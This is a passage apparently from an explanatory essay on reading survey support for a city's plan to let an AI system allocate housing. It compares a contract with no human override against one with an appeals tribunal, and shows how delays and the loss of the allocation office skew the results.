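Residents' support falls by half when they learn that nobody could overturn a decision or end the system. Among people on the waiting list, it falls from 58 points to 17. Deliberation increases support for the version with human control and reduces it for the version without, so the drop isn't just a hasty reaction to bad news.

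The mayor can therefore claim public backing for letting AI allocate flats, but not for this contract. The council could still vote for the contract, perhaps because it is much cheaper, but it would have to defend that choice without citing the 62%.

Suppose the city instead keeps a small allocation team and sets up the tribunal. A year later, 70% of residents support the system, but support among people on the waiting list has fallen from 71% to 49%. Applicants have discovered that the tribunal takes eight months to hear an appeal, by which time another family has moved into the flat. In practice, they have little of the control they supported, so the city needs to speed up the tribunal or hold disputed flats empty, and then repeat the survey.

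If the city had signed the original contract, the survey a year later would have been much harder to interpret. With the allocation office gone, a resident might have supported keeping the AI system only because the alternative was three years with nobody to allocate flats.
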